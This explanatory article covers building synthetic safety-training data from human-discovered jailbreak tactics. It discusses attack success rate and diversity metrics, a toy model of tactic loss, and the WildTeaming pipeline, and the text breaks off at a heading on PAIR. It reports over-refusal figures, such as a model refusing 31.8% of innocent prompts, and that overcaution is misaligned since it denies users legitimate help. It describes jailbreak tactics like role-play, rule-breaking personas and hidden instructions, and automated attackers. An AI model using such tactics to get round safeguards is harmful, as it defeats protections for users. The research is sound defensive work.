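# Seeding synthetic safety data with attack tactics discovered by people

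## Background: human attacks and synthetic safety data

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Users have looked for ways around that training since the first public chatbots, and many have found them. Training the next model to resist a newly discovered attack requires examples, often thousands, which people are slow to write. So developers give the attacks that people have discovered to a language model and have it write the examples.

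The practice grew out of red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weak points. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to United States military simulations of the 1960s, in which one team played the adversary. In most fields a red team produces a report, but red teaming a language model also produces text, which is the kind of data these models train on.

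### What safety data contain

Safety training data consist of harmful requests paired with refusals and benign look-alikes paired with helpful replies. The look-alikes resemble harmful requests in topic or wording, but the model should answer them. A model trained only on the harmful requests could score perfectly by refusing everything that sounds dangerous, including a programmer's question about how to kill a process.

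*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) measured how models respond to harmful and innocent prompts that share the same sentence frame. The researchers cut the harmful words out of harmful prompts and filled the gaps with either harmful or innocent ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in the main test. It also refused 31.8% of the innocent prompts, and 56% of innocent prompts in jailbreak wording, apparently reacting to the wording more than to the request. Some of those refusals may have been right, since safety experts who checked a sample of the data agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the innocent ones.

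The same material trains a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs, outputs or both. The guardrail learns to produce a label, rather than the refusal or answer that the model learns to produce. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents from the Chinese company Ant Group. Its developers had 74 open models write risky items, each paired with a harmless item that shared its surface features, so that the classifier could not rely on keywords. More than half of the 935,405 user queries in the final training set are labeled as no risk.

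### A request and its wrapping

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot is trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot declines to answer. This is a vanilla request, meaning that the user asks directly. Another customer asks for a short scene in which two librarians argue about the last chapter, and the chatbot names the murderer in the scene. This second prompt is a jailbreak because it gets an answer that the chatbot's training should have prevented.

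Both customers want the same thing, but the second makes the request through role-play. Role-play is a tactic here, meaning a reusable way of presenting a request. The customer could use it equally well to ask about any other novel. Another tactic, such as writing in a foreign language, could also be used to ask about this one. Researchers call a request that uses such a tactic adversarial.

The bookshop's staff could save the librarian prompt (the seed) and give it to a language model (the generator) to write new prompts. They might ask for the same scene rewritten for 500 other novels (proliferation), or for a prompt that combines role-play with a foreign language (composition). Producing many synthetic examples from a few seeds in either way is called amplification.

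Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the separation of request from wrapping as mathematics. An attack is a transformation $\tau$ that turns a base request $P$ into a new prompt $\tau(P)$. The target system $L$ responds, and a judge $J$, which may be a person or another model, returns 1 if the response counts as a success and 0 if it does not. For one attempt on each of $n$ requests, the attack success rate (ASR) is

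$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big).$$

The judge compares the response with the original request $P_i$. A charming scene about librarians that never names the murderer scores 0.

When each request gets several attempts, the ASR depends on whether one counts attempts or requests. If the staff try ten jailbreaks on each of ten novels, and 12 of the 100 attempts work, spread over six novels, the ASR is 12% by attempt or 60% by novel. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons are invalid because the studies measured different things under the same name, or because the judge was a poor measure of what the researchers meant by harm. One study's ASR is therefore a poor guide to another's unless both counted in the same way.

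### Where the attacks come from

The most obvious source of human attacks is paid workers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and try to make it misbehave. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, and most of them earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At that rate, the full set would have cost between $58,000 and $74,000 in wages, excluding staff time, which an AI company can easily afford.

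The nearly 39,000 attack attempts were less varied than their number suggests. About 50 of the workers wrote about 80% of them. Some workers reused a single template, changing only a word or two each time, because the pay rewarded speed. When the researchers informally tried the models themselves, they found successful role-play attacks of a kind missing from the dataset, though the tactic now seems elementary.

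Skilled attackers find more attacks but cost more. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats its whole biosafety challenge, from $25,000 to $50,000. Open contests spread the cost over many amateurs, but few attempts succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in which 464 participants attacked AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. They produced 8,648 successful attacks in 271,588 chats, about one for every 31 chats. Such contests have become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists repeated rounds of one contest from late 2025 to August 2026.

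Ordinary users also attack chatbots, for amusement or because they want the answer, and a company with a popular chatbot already has the conversations. It doesn't have to commission these attacks, and they reflect what people try when they aren't being paid. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of such jailbreakers, who approach each prompt as a new puzzle and change their techniques as defences improve. The expense is in finding the attacks, which are unlabelled and mixed in with a much larger number of innocent questions, in logs that also contain users' private information. The WildTeaming pipeline starts from logs of this kind.

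Attack prompts cost least when another language model writes them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters, write half a million questions, which they put to a chatbot built on the same model. A classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it more for questions that drew more offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, more than 40% of questions succeeded, but 78% of them shared one word because the model had converged on variations of a single hypothetical question. The training included a penalty meant to prevent this sort of collapse, but at its weakest setting the penalty failed to do so.

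More recent generators are also limited by their own safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that a well-aligned model is likely to refuse even to translate a harmful prompt, so they removed the harmful words before giving the generator the rest.

### Why developers combine them

People and models tend to find different failures. Perez and colleagues compared their model-generated questions with questions written by paid human adversaries. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the generator's questions before reinforcement learning and at most 19% after it. The people provoked the chatbot, whereas the generator mostly asked innocent-looking questions that happened to draw offensive replies. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which human panels were far better than the automated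 methods of the time at attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) provides some direct evidence that attack methods from people and models work better together than separately. It describes an automated attacker that draws on a library of attack methods. The attack success rate (ASR) was 75% with only human-devised methods in the library and 78% with only model-proposed methods. It was higher with both, though the paper reports the figure as 82% in one place and 86% in another. The three-point difference between human-devised and model-proposed methods is too small to rank one above the other, and the gain from combining them is also modest.

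Mulla and colleagues found a larger gap on Crucible, a site where people try to trick protected models. Attackers who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted, compared with 47.6% for those who typed by hand. But people who write scripts are probably more skilled attackers already, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) lists the wide range of human skill as one reason such comparisons mislead. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out, and seeding divides the work in much the same way.

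*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early version of that division. It uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with room for one prompt in each of the 100 cells. At each step the program takes a prompt from one cell and chooses another cell as its destination, favouring cells whose prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new category and then the new style. If the result is too close to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the model's answer to the destination cell's current prompt. The cell keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model from Meta.

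The method doesn't need a starting dataset of human attacks. It still relies on human knowledge, because the researchers chose the ten styles and wrote examples of each by hand. They also fixed the destination cell in advance, partly because the rewriting model might otherwise miss whole categories. *RainbowPlus* (2025), a later variant, first fills the grid with prompts from existing benchmarks and can keep several in each cell.

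In one *Rainbow Teaming* experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues removed the rule against close copies. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 92% to 99%, but self-BLEU, a measure of how much the texts in a set repeat one another's wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had begun to reuse its best prompts across the grid, much as Gopher had converged on one question.

In the other, they trained the target to refuse, using 1,200 of the prompts. The ASR fell from 92% to 0.3% on 300 held-out prompts from separate runs, but the same generator had written these in the same ten styles as the training prompts. When they ran the whole search again, letting it adapt to the trained model, the ASR reached 39%. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis by Samvelyan (2024), reports that the method helped Meta's developers test and improve the safety of Llama 3.

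### The common pipeline

Later pipelines differ in scale and purpose, but most are versions of the same five steps.

1. Collect the seeds, from red teamers, contests or logs. There may be thousands of them or only one.
2. Extract the tactics, so that the wrapping and the request can vary separately. Some developers have a model describe each tactic in a sentence or two. Others skip this step and pass on the raw prompt.
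3. Generate new examples by giving the generator a seed or a description, often with a fresh request to carry. Benign look-alikes can come out of the same step. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026) the generator turns each harmful prompt into a harmful paraphrase, which the model should refuse, and a benign counterpart, which it should answer.
4. Filter the output. Other models check the labels, and software removes near-duplicates. The developers of SingGuard-NSFA had one model label each item and a larger one label it again, and threw out any item on which the two disagreed. In their second round of generation they also balanced the examples across the 74 generators, so that no single one would dominate.
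5. Train the model or the guardrail, then test it on attacks that were never in the data. Neuwinger and colleagues divided their data by seed, so that no descendant of a test seed entered training. Otherwise a model could pass the test by recognising a close cousin of something it had already seen.

The third step can produce hundreds of prompts from each seed. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 English prompts into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, or about 720 per seed. Models produced almost all of the variation among those 720.

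Generated text also tends to be more uniform than its starting material. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a self-BLEU of 0.19 for its plain seed questions and 0.43 for the jailbreaks that an automated attacker built from them. Some of that rise is unavoidable, because jailbreaks share wrappings that plain questions lack. The rest may be regression to the generator, in which synthetic examples drift from their human seeds towards the wording, structure and tactics that the generating model tends to produce. It is unclear whether a hundred thousand synthetic attacks built from a handful of human ones still contain what was new in the handful, or mostly what the generator would have written without it.

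## How novelty is defined and measured

A human attack can be new in four ways, and amplification may keep some of them and lose others. First, the wording can be new while the tactic stays the same, as when the two arguing librarians in the bookshop's saved prompt become museum guards. Second, the tactic can be new, as when a prompt switches to a foreign language and the staff have never seen anyone do that. Third, the combination can be new. Librarians who argue in Portuguese combine two tactics that the staff may have seen only separately. Fourth, the attack may fit no tactic on anyone's list. If every saved prompt is a single message and a customer spreads the question over a week of innocent messages, no mixture of the saved tactics would produce that attack.

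New wording is the easiest kind of novelty to generate and probably the least useful, since a model that has learned to refuse an attack about librarians will often refuse the same attack rewritten about museum guards. The main reason to pay people is to find attacks that don't fit any known tactic. Once somebody describes such an attack, it becomes a known tactic too.

### Comparing texts

Most measures of variety compare the synthetic texts with one another. By self-BLEU, a thorough paraphrase of an old attack counts as new. Many researchers therefore use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) that usually points in a similar direction for texts of similar meaning. For $n$ texts with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the mean pairwise distance is

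$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_j\rVert}\right).$$

A set of identical prompts scores 0. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that prompts with a high score may not differ in attack style or in the type of harm they ask for. An embedding reflects both the request and how it is framed, so 500 versions of the librarian prompt, each for a different novel, could look varied even though they all use the same tactic.

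In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate an attack's style from its goal. They removed from each attack's embedding the part that lay in the subspace spanned by the embeddings of the attackers' goals, and treated the remainder as style. An attacker rewarded for variety of style had almost the same overall distance as one rewarded for overall variety (0.14 and 0.15), but a larger style distance (0.48 and 0.38), with considerable variation between runs. The researchers also read the attacks and found that those from an older method, which had scored as fairly diverse, were "fairly uniform to the human eye".

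Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Active Attacks*, that prompts with a high embedding distance clustered in a few categories of harm. They proposed a categorical distance, which is 0 for two prompts in the same category and 1 otherwise. This is a better measure of the variety of requests, but it doesn't measure tactics, so ten role-plays about ten kinds of crime would get the maximum score.

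Prompt length also distorts the distance. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. Even before training, pairs of short prompts had a mean distance of about 0.25 and pairs of long ones about 0.20. After training, the prompts kept only 61% to 63% of their original spread, but they had also grown longer, and comparing prompts of similar length raised the figure to between 68% and 72%. A filter for near-duplicates would have missed most of this narrowing, because at least 79% of the prompts stayed below its similarity cutoff of 0.95. Tava points out that paraphrases of one template can stay below that cutoff.

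These distances compare synthetic prompts only with each other, so none of them can measure drift from the human originals. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) adds the distance between each successful prompt and its seed. A large distance is still ambiguous, because the generator may have produced something new or just reverted to its usual output. Telling which happened would also require measuring how close the prompt is to what the same generator writes without a seed.

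### Counting tactics and successes

A more direct approach is to identify the tactics in each prompt and count them. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), which introduced the WildTeaming pipeline, reports both similarity and tactic counts for several attack methods, and the two measures rank the methods differently. AutoDAN mutates jailbreaks that people wrote, while PAIR has a language model repeatedly revise its own attempts. Among successful attacks on a small open chatbot, AutoDAN's were nearly identical to one another, with a mean similarity of 0.969, compared with 0.530 for PAIR's. But AutoDAN's attacks contained 36 distinct tactics and PAIR's contained 27, probably because a long human-written template holds many tactics and its near-copies keep them. WildTeaming's own attacks were about as similar to one another as PAIR's (0.527) but contained 55 distinct tactics.

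Larger samples contain more tactics, so comparisons need samples of equal size. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an automated attacker that uses hidden instructions against AI agents. Its successful attacks covered 31 of the 34 techniques in its catalogue, while a rival that succeeded in about twice as many test scenarios covered 21. When the comparison used 98 successes from each method, the lead over the best competitor narrowed to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. With only about eight successes each, the competitor covered more techniques because it used about five per attack, while *AutoPI*'s system used fewer than two.

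Scoring an attacker against the catalogue from which it builds its attacks is also somewhat circular. *AutoPI* checked its result with embeddings, which don't depend on the catalogue. Its lead disappeared over the full set of scenarios, where the best competitor matched it with one embedding model and beat it with another. A seeding pipeline that extracts tactics from human attacks and then counts those tactics in its output has the same problem.

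A count also gives a tactic that appears once the same weight as one that appears ten thousand times. *ASPIRE* (2026), another study of attacks on agents, therefore reports two measures of how evenly the attacks spread over categories. If $p_k$ is the share of attacks in category $k$, the Gini–Simpson index is $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, the chance that two attacks drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different categories. Rare categories barely affect this index because squaring makes their small shares very small. The second measure, Shannon entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, gives them more weight.

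These counts all exclude attacks outside the known tactics. Tava gave each successful attack whichever of seven labels had the closest description, or "Other" if none was close enough. None of the 6,177 successes in the pooled samples was labeled "Other". The attacker may have invented no new tactics, but a lenient cutoff would produce the same result, and no person checked the labels.

The WildTeaming developers also measured success at finding several distinct attacks on the same request. Let $\text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$ be the share of requests for which a method finds $i$ distinct successful attacks in 30 tries. They averaged this over $i$ from 1 to 5:

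$$\text{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\text{ASR}_{30}^{@i}.$$

The new measure looks for five distinct attacks per request, so a method that always finds exactly one scores 20%. The methods had similar ordinary attack success rates (ASR), with WildTeaming at 93.1%, PAIR at 94.3% and AutoDAN at 89.3%. On the new measure they scored 88.1%, 59.5% and 19.4%, so AutoDAN had essentially one attack per request. This improves on counting single successes. But two attacks counted as distinct if their embedding similarity was below 0.75, so five role-plays in sufficiently different words could count as five attacks. The score also counts in full any attacks the generator would have written without human help.

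### Testing on human attacks

Varied data are useful to a developer only if the trained model resists attacks that weren't in its training data. Developers can test this by keeping some human attacks out of training and measuring how many succeed. A test set from the pipeline itself can make the data look more effective than they are. A model trained on WildTeaming's examples gave harmful answers to 1.7% of the pipeline's own test attacks and to 14.0% of a set of jailbreak templates written by people. The two sets contain different requests, so the gap can't be attributed to novelty alone.

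Attacks from other programs are a weak substitute for attacks by people. Yun and colleagues trained four models on prompts from their method, and the models resisted 99.7% of attacks from a range of automated methods. But all of those methods used the same 1.5-billion-parameter attacker model, so the training data and the test may share its patterns.

Even with a good set of human attacks, a single overall score combines the four kinds of novelty. If most of the test attacks use old tactics in new words, a model can score well without having learned anything about new tactics, so evaluators have to sort the attacks by what is new in them. The test also needs benign look-alikes, as the training data do.

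### The arithmetic of composition

Composition seems to promise novelty in almost unlimited amounts. The WildTeaming developers mined 5,688 clusters of tactics from chat logs. The number of ways to choose three of them is

$$\binom{5688}{3}=\frac{5688\times 5687\times 5686}{6}\approx 30.7\ \text{billion}.$$

The training set has 82,728 adversarial harmful examples. If each used three tactics, and no two used the same three, they would cover only about 2.7 of every million possible triples.

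In practice, the developers drew two to seven tactics for each example, and only from the 500 most frequent clusters. Those 500 clusters form about 20.7 million possible triples, and 82,728 three-tactic examples could cover at most 0.4% of them. The developers left out the other 5,188 clusters, 91% of the list. These are the rarer clusters, where one would expect to find most of what was unusual in the logs.

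The size of the space also depends on how finely one divides tactics. Several WildTeaming clusters overlap. For example, one includes giving the model a role that encourages harmful behaviour, and another is role-play as an entity that breaks rules. *AutoPI*'s catalogue covers a different sort of attack, but its 34 techniques show roughly how a coarser list changes the calculation. They form 5,984 triples, and 82,728 examples could cover each of those nearly 14 times. The same number of examples can therefore seem to cover a tiny fraction of the space or all of it, depending on the list used.

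A new triple need not be a new kind of attack under either list. A list of 5,688 tactics can produce billions of triples without adding a new tactic. A model that already recognises role-play may refuse a role-play in a foreign language with a claim of urgency, even if it has never seen those three together. Some combinations do matter, because the tactics interact so that the triple succeeds even though each tactic fails on its own. Finding them requires comparing the triple's success rate with those of its single tactics and pairs.

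The generator may not make full use of the tactics it is given either. In WildTeaming's small test on 41 requests, raising the number of randomly chosen tactics per prompt from one to six increased the number of distinct tactics in the successful attacks only from 30 to 42. The mean similarity between attacks on the same request fell only from 0.764 to 0.744.

### A toy model of tactic loss

Composition adds combinations, but rewriting can remove tactics. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A rare tactic starts in 10% of the examples, and each of the others carries a common one. When the generator rewrites an example, a rare tactic survives with probability 0.5 and a common one with probability 0.9. The developers discard any example that has lost its tactic, then feed the rest back for another round. After $k$ rounds, the rare tactic's share is

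$$s_k=\frac{0.1\times 0.5^k}{0.1\times 0.5^k+0.9\times 0.9^k}.$$

After three rounds, the probability of meeting the rare tactic is $0.0125/0.6686$, or about 1.9%. Each round multiplies the odds of meeting it by $5/9$, so moderate losses compound quickly.

If the developers rewrite the human seeds in each round, rather than the last round's output, every batch is one rewrite away from the human seeds.

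| Round | Share if the generator rewrites its last output | Share if it rewrites the human seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 5.8% |

Each rewriting can still lose a tactic when the developers return to the seeds, but the losses don't compound. The developers can correct for the remaining loss by rewriting the rare seeds 1.8 times as often. Returning to the seeds helps most with a tactic that only one person has found. Three rewritings in a row keep such a tactic with probability $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. Three separate rewritings of the original take the same amount of work, and at least one of them keeps the tactic with probability 87.5%.

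The usual measures would change little even though the rare tactic loses four-fifths of its share over the three rounds. If nine common tactics share the remaining examples equally, the Gini–Simpson index falls from 0.900 to 0.893, and entropy, as a fraction of its maximum, from 1 to 0.977. The number of tactics stays at ten.

How often techniques survive rewriting has to be measured. Studies of repeated paraphrase have measured drift in ordinary text, and *AutoPI* provides limited evidence about attacks. In one configuration, the system rewrote a single strong human seed up to 600 times per scenario, and 99% of the successful versions kept at least one of the seed's techniques. That is encouraging, but keeping at least one was easier because the seed had several, and the figure excludes failed rewrites.

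### A control experiment

To find out what the human seeds contribute, one could train three copies of the same model on equal amounts of different data:

- **Seeded:** the generator writes attacks from human seeds.
- **Unseeded:** the same generator writes attacks for the same requests, with the same instructions but no seeds.
- **Raw human:** the human attacks themselves, with no rewriting.

All three should use the same refusals, benign examples and training settings. The test consists of human attacks that appeared after the developers collected the seeds and, ideally, after the generator's training ended. Otherwise, its training data may include descriptions of the test attacks.

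The unseeded data are the crucial comparison. They will contain some human tactics, because the generator's training data included descriptions of famous jailbreaks, so they show what the developers could have had without collecting any seeds. If the model trained on seeded data resists later human attacks no better than the one trained on unseeded data, regression to the generator has erased the seeds' benefit. If it does better than the unseeded model but worse than the one trained on raw human attacks, rewriting has preserved only part of that benefit.

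If every model trains on the same amount of data, that amount has to be small, because raw human attacks are scarce. A fourth model, trained on the full synthetic set, would show whether more data makes up for what rewriting loses. The test set also has to be fairly large, because telling an attack success rate of 10% from one of 14% takes roughly a thousand independent attacks per model. A thousand variations on a few people's favourite templates would count as far fewer.

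## WildTeaming: mining and combining tactics from chat logs

WildTeaming takes its seed tactics from jailbreaks that chatbot users wrote without being asked to. Researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two other universities built it in 2024. In the mining stage, GPT-4 reads these jailbreaks and lists the tactics in them. In the composition stage, a generator takes a new harmful request and a few of the listed tactics, and writes a prompt that applies them to the request.

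### From conversations to tactics

The developers began with two public collections of chat logs: LMSYS-Chat-1M, which holds a million conversations, and WildChat, which holds more than half a million conversations with ChatGPT. They kept only conversations that had a single user message and in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged either the prompt or the reply as harmful. They accepted a flag on the reply alone because the tool sometimes misses subtly worded prompts.

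Many flagged prompts are plain harmful requests with no tactic to extract. To screen these out, the developers ran the prompts through Tulu2-7B, a small open model with light safety training, which should refuse a plain request but comply with a jailbreak. They used Llama Guard, a guardrail from Meta, to judge the replies and kept the 16,854 prompts that produced a harmful reply.

The researchers then read about 200 of these prompts themselves, a little over 1%, and defined 35 tactics. The tactics include giving the model a personality, hiding the request among irrelevant instructions, and putting the request into another format, such as a play script.

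GPT-4 analyzed the remaining prompts. For each one, it wrote the plain request underneath, compared the two, and listed every tactic that separated them, using the 35 known tactics or adding new ones. It quoted the relevant excerpt and gave a reason for each tactic, and wrote a short definition for each new one. This produced 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt.

Many of these tactics were the same idea, often under very different names, so the developers compared their definitions. They turned each definition into an embedding and grouped similar ones, using a threshold of 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters.

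### Attacks that never reach GPT-4

Because the data contains only single messages, it excludes any attack that needs several. For example, it would not include the bookshop customer who spreads a question over a week of innocent messages.

The pipeline is also most likely to miss the attacks that are best at evading its moderation tool. A jailbreak enters the data only if the tool flags the prompt or the reply. If both are in code words that the tool doesn't recognise, the developers never see the attack.

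If a prompt depends on a skill that Tulu2-7B lacks, such as reading a cipher, the model gives a useless reply and the developers discard the prompt, even if it would work on a stronger model. Some plain requests also pass the test. A model trained on the same instruction data answered 20.8% of the plain harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The manual list may have the same problem, since some of its 35 tactics, such as asking politely and making an unusual request, are close to plain requests.

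Llama Guard also makes errors. *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024), a summary by one of WildTeaming's developers, describes it as much less effective on adversarial prompts from real users. The developers also rejected existing classifiers of this kind for a later filter because they made systematic errors on the data. Llama Guard's task at the mining stage was probably easier, since a harmful reply is often easier to recognize than the prompt that produced it. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* doesn't report how many conversations each filter removed, so the size of these losses is unknown.

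### Tactics in GPT-4's words

When an attack does get through, the composition stage works mainly from GPT-4's description of it. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's chatbot to write a quarrel between two librarians that escalates until one of them blurts out the murderer's name. GPT-4 might describe the tactic as placing the request in a fictional conversation, which is correct but leaves out the quarrel. A generator working from that description could have the librarians discuss the plot calmly, without the escalation that may have made the original prompt work.

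The developers can give the generator excerpts from users' prompts as examples, which preserves some detail. But the instructions tell it to use them only to understand the tactic, and not to let their content limit its creativity.

Clustering removes some distinctions that GPT-4 had recorded. One cluster is named for role-play as a rule-breaking character but also contains threats to the model's existence, which are a different tactic. Clustering also splits some tactics, such as role-play, across several clusters.

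GPT-4 also seems to overcount tactics in prompts that contain few. The developers ran the same extraction on 500 prompts from *Safety-Tuned Llamas*, a dataset they describe as mostly plain harmful requests, and got 1.82 tactics per prompt. The instructions encourage this by requiring an exhaustive list and including an example in which one short prompt contains five tactics. Some of the six tactics per jailbreak are probably noise too. The developers report no human check of these labels.

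WildTeaming preserves single tactics better than combinations. It splits a user's prompt with six tactics into six separate entries in the list. The developers charted which of the common tactics tend to occur together, but the composition stage ignores this and draws tactics at random, so a combination that a user found by trial and error is unlikely to come up again. Some later pipelines instead choose combinations based on their success.

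Some tactics also remain tied to the requests they came with. Several of the 20 largest clusters concern sexual content, which many of these users evidently wanted, but giving the model a sexual persona does little to disguise a question about tax fraud.

It is hard to tell how much of the list is unusual. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* gives percentages for 15 common tactics, which add up to about 77%, and for the 20 largest clusters, which add up to about 26%, but doesn't explain what they are percentages of. The 15 tactics may be broad headings that each cover many clusters, and at least 13 of them have a clear counterpart among the 35 on the manual list. If so, most of the tactics GPT-4 extracted from 16,854 prompts are variations on those the researchers had noticed in the first 200. The remaining quarter or so includes the tactics that the developers say earlier work had not documented systematically,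 such as hiding harm in humour.

### Are chat logs richer than other sources?

The developers ran the same extraction on several other sources and concluded that the chat logs contain the richest set of tactics. The other sources included DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of jailbreak templates that people wrote; TrustLLM, a benchmark that includes templated jailbreaks; PAIR, the automated attacker from the previous section; and HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, two public safety training sets.

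| Source | Prompts | Tactics | Clusters | Clusters per 100 tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 5.4 |
| DAN | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 11.6 |
| TrustLLM | 1,400 | 4,531 | 280 | 6.2 |
| PAIR | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 8.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 884 | 66 | 7.5 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 1,034 | 84 | 8.1 |

The logs have by far the most clusters, but this comparison is misleading because they also supplied 25 times as many prompts as the DAN set. The logs rank last in the final column, which is just as misleading because common tactics repeat, so the number of clusters per tactic falls as any sample grows.

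A fair comparison needs samples of equal size, and the published totals allow a rough one. In a random half of the prompts, each cluster has at least an even chance of appearing, so the half should contain at least half of the clusters on average. The same reasoning applies to any other fraction. A random 500 prompts from the logs should therefore contain at least

$$5688\times\frac{500}{16854}\approx 169$$

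clusters, which is twice the figure for Safe-RLHF. The logs really are richer than the public training sets, although the developers had already screened them for attacks that worked. The contrast with HH-RLHF is especially large. The paper credits that dataset to Anthropic's crowdworker project, and GPT-4 found only 1.77 tactics per prompt in it, no more than it found in mostly plain requests.

The totals don't show whether the logs are more varied than the DAN set. A random 666 prompts from the logs should contain at least 225 clusters, but the true number could be above or below DAN's 510. The totals also don't show whether the logs are more varied than PAIR's output at equal size, since 400 prompts from the logs should contain at least 135 clusters and PAIR's 400 contain 162. But 400 DAN prompts should contain at least 306 clusters, nearly twice as many as PAIR's. This is good evidence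 that people's jailbreaks vary more than one automated attacker's, though it comes from the 666 DAN prompts and not from the logs of a million conversations.

### Composition

The composition stage starts from a plain request $P$ and a random set of tactics $T$. The generator $M$ then writes an attack $A$:

$$A\sim M(\cdot\mid P,T).$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that $A$ is a random sample, so the same request and tactics can produce different attacks. To compare WildTeaming with other attack methods, the developers used Mixtral-8×7B, an open model from Mistral, to write the attacks. For the training data they used both Mixtral and GPT-4, because the two write different attacks even from the same tactics.

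Under the instructions, the generator should write a prompt that uses as many of the tactics as possible, unless they clash with the request or with one another. It may also add tactics that aren't in the set. Both rules are reasonable, since random draws produce some absurd combinations, but they also let the generator skip tactics that fit badly and use its usual ones instead.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* confirms in a footnote that the tactics drawn for an attack don't always appear in it, but doesn't report how often they do. That rate corresponds to the survival probability in the earlier toy model. The developers could have estimated it by running GPT-4's extraction on the finished attacks and comparing the results with the tactics drawn.

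Even a full count of surviving tactics would not show which ones the generator applied weakly. Suppose the bookshop's staff draw humour and role-play, and the generator writes its standard role-play with a joke at the end. Both tactics are present, but the joke adds nothing to the attack. A user could instead have hidden the whole request inside a comic routine.

The training data shows signs of the generators' habits. The developers had to remove some of the prompts that began with a few stock openings. Even after that, the words "you are a" occur 15,371 times in the 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts. People write that too, so the count is weak evidence without a comparison with the logs. A three-word phrase from the worked example in the generator's instructions is stronger evidence, occurring 5,086 times. Some of these prompts may have been given the tactic that the phrase illustrates,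 but the generator probably also copied from the example. The developers acknowledge that their synthetic prompts don't fully resemble those of real users and may inherit the styles of the models that wrote them.

### The off-topic and low-risk filters

Rewriting can also change or obscure the request, so two classifiers check each attack. One of them, the off-topic filter, uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The developers reject an attack if the model judges that it contradicts the original request. This test is loose because a prompt about a different subject may neither follow from the request nor contradict it, and would then pass.

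The low-risk filter estimates whether the prompt is still harmful. The developers built it on Llama 2 7B and trained it on 16,272 prompts. GPT-4 labeled each prompt four times under different instructions, and the developers kept a prompt only if all four labels agreed. The filter matched human labels on 90% of plain prompts but only 81% of adversarial ones.

If either filter rejects an attack, the pipeline starts again with a fresh draw of tactics. This disadvantages tactics that disguise a request unusually well, because the pipeline rejects an attack if the classifier can't detect the harm in it. Requiring all four labels to agree probably makes this worse, since it keeps the hardest cases out of the classifier's training.

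The developers tested the filters on 41 requests, with Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, as the target. The attack success rate (ASR) was 95.1% with or without filtering, but filtering reduced the average number of tries needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46. It also raised $\text{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5}$, the averaged score for finding one to five distinct attacks, from 83.4% to 86.8%.

Filtering made the attacks on each request slightly more alike. Their mean similarity rose from 0.714 to 0.731, whether the low-risk filter was used alone or both filters were used. The successful attacks contained 30 tactic clusters without filters, 27 with the low-risk filter and 31 with both. The counts show no consistent loss of tactics, but a test on 41 requests would be unlikely to reveal the loss of a rare tactic.

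### Comparison with PAIR

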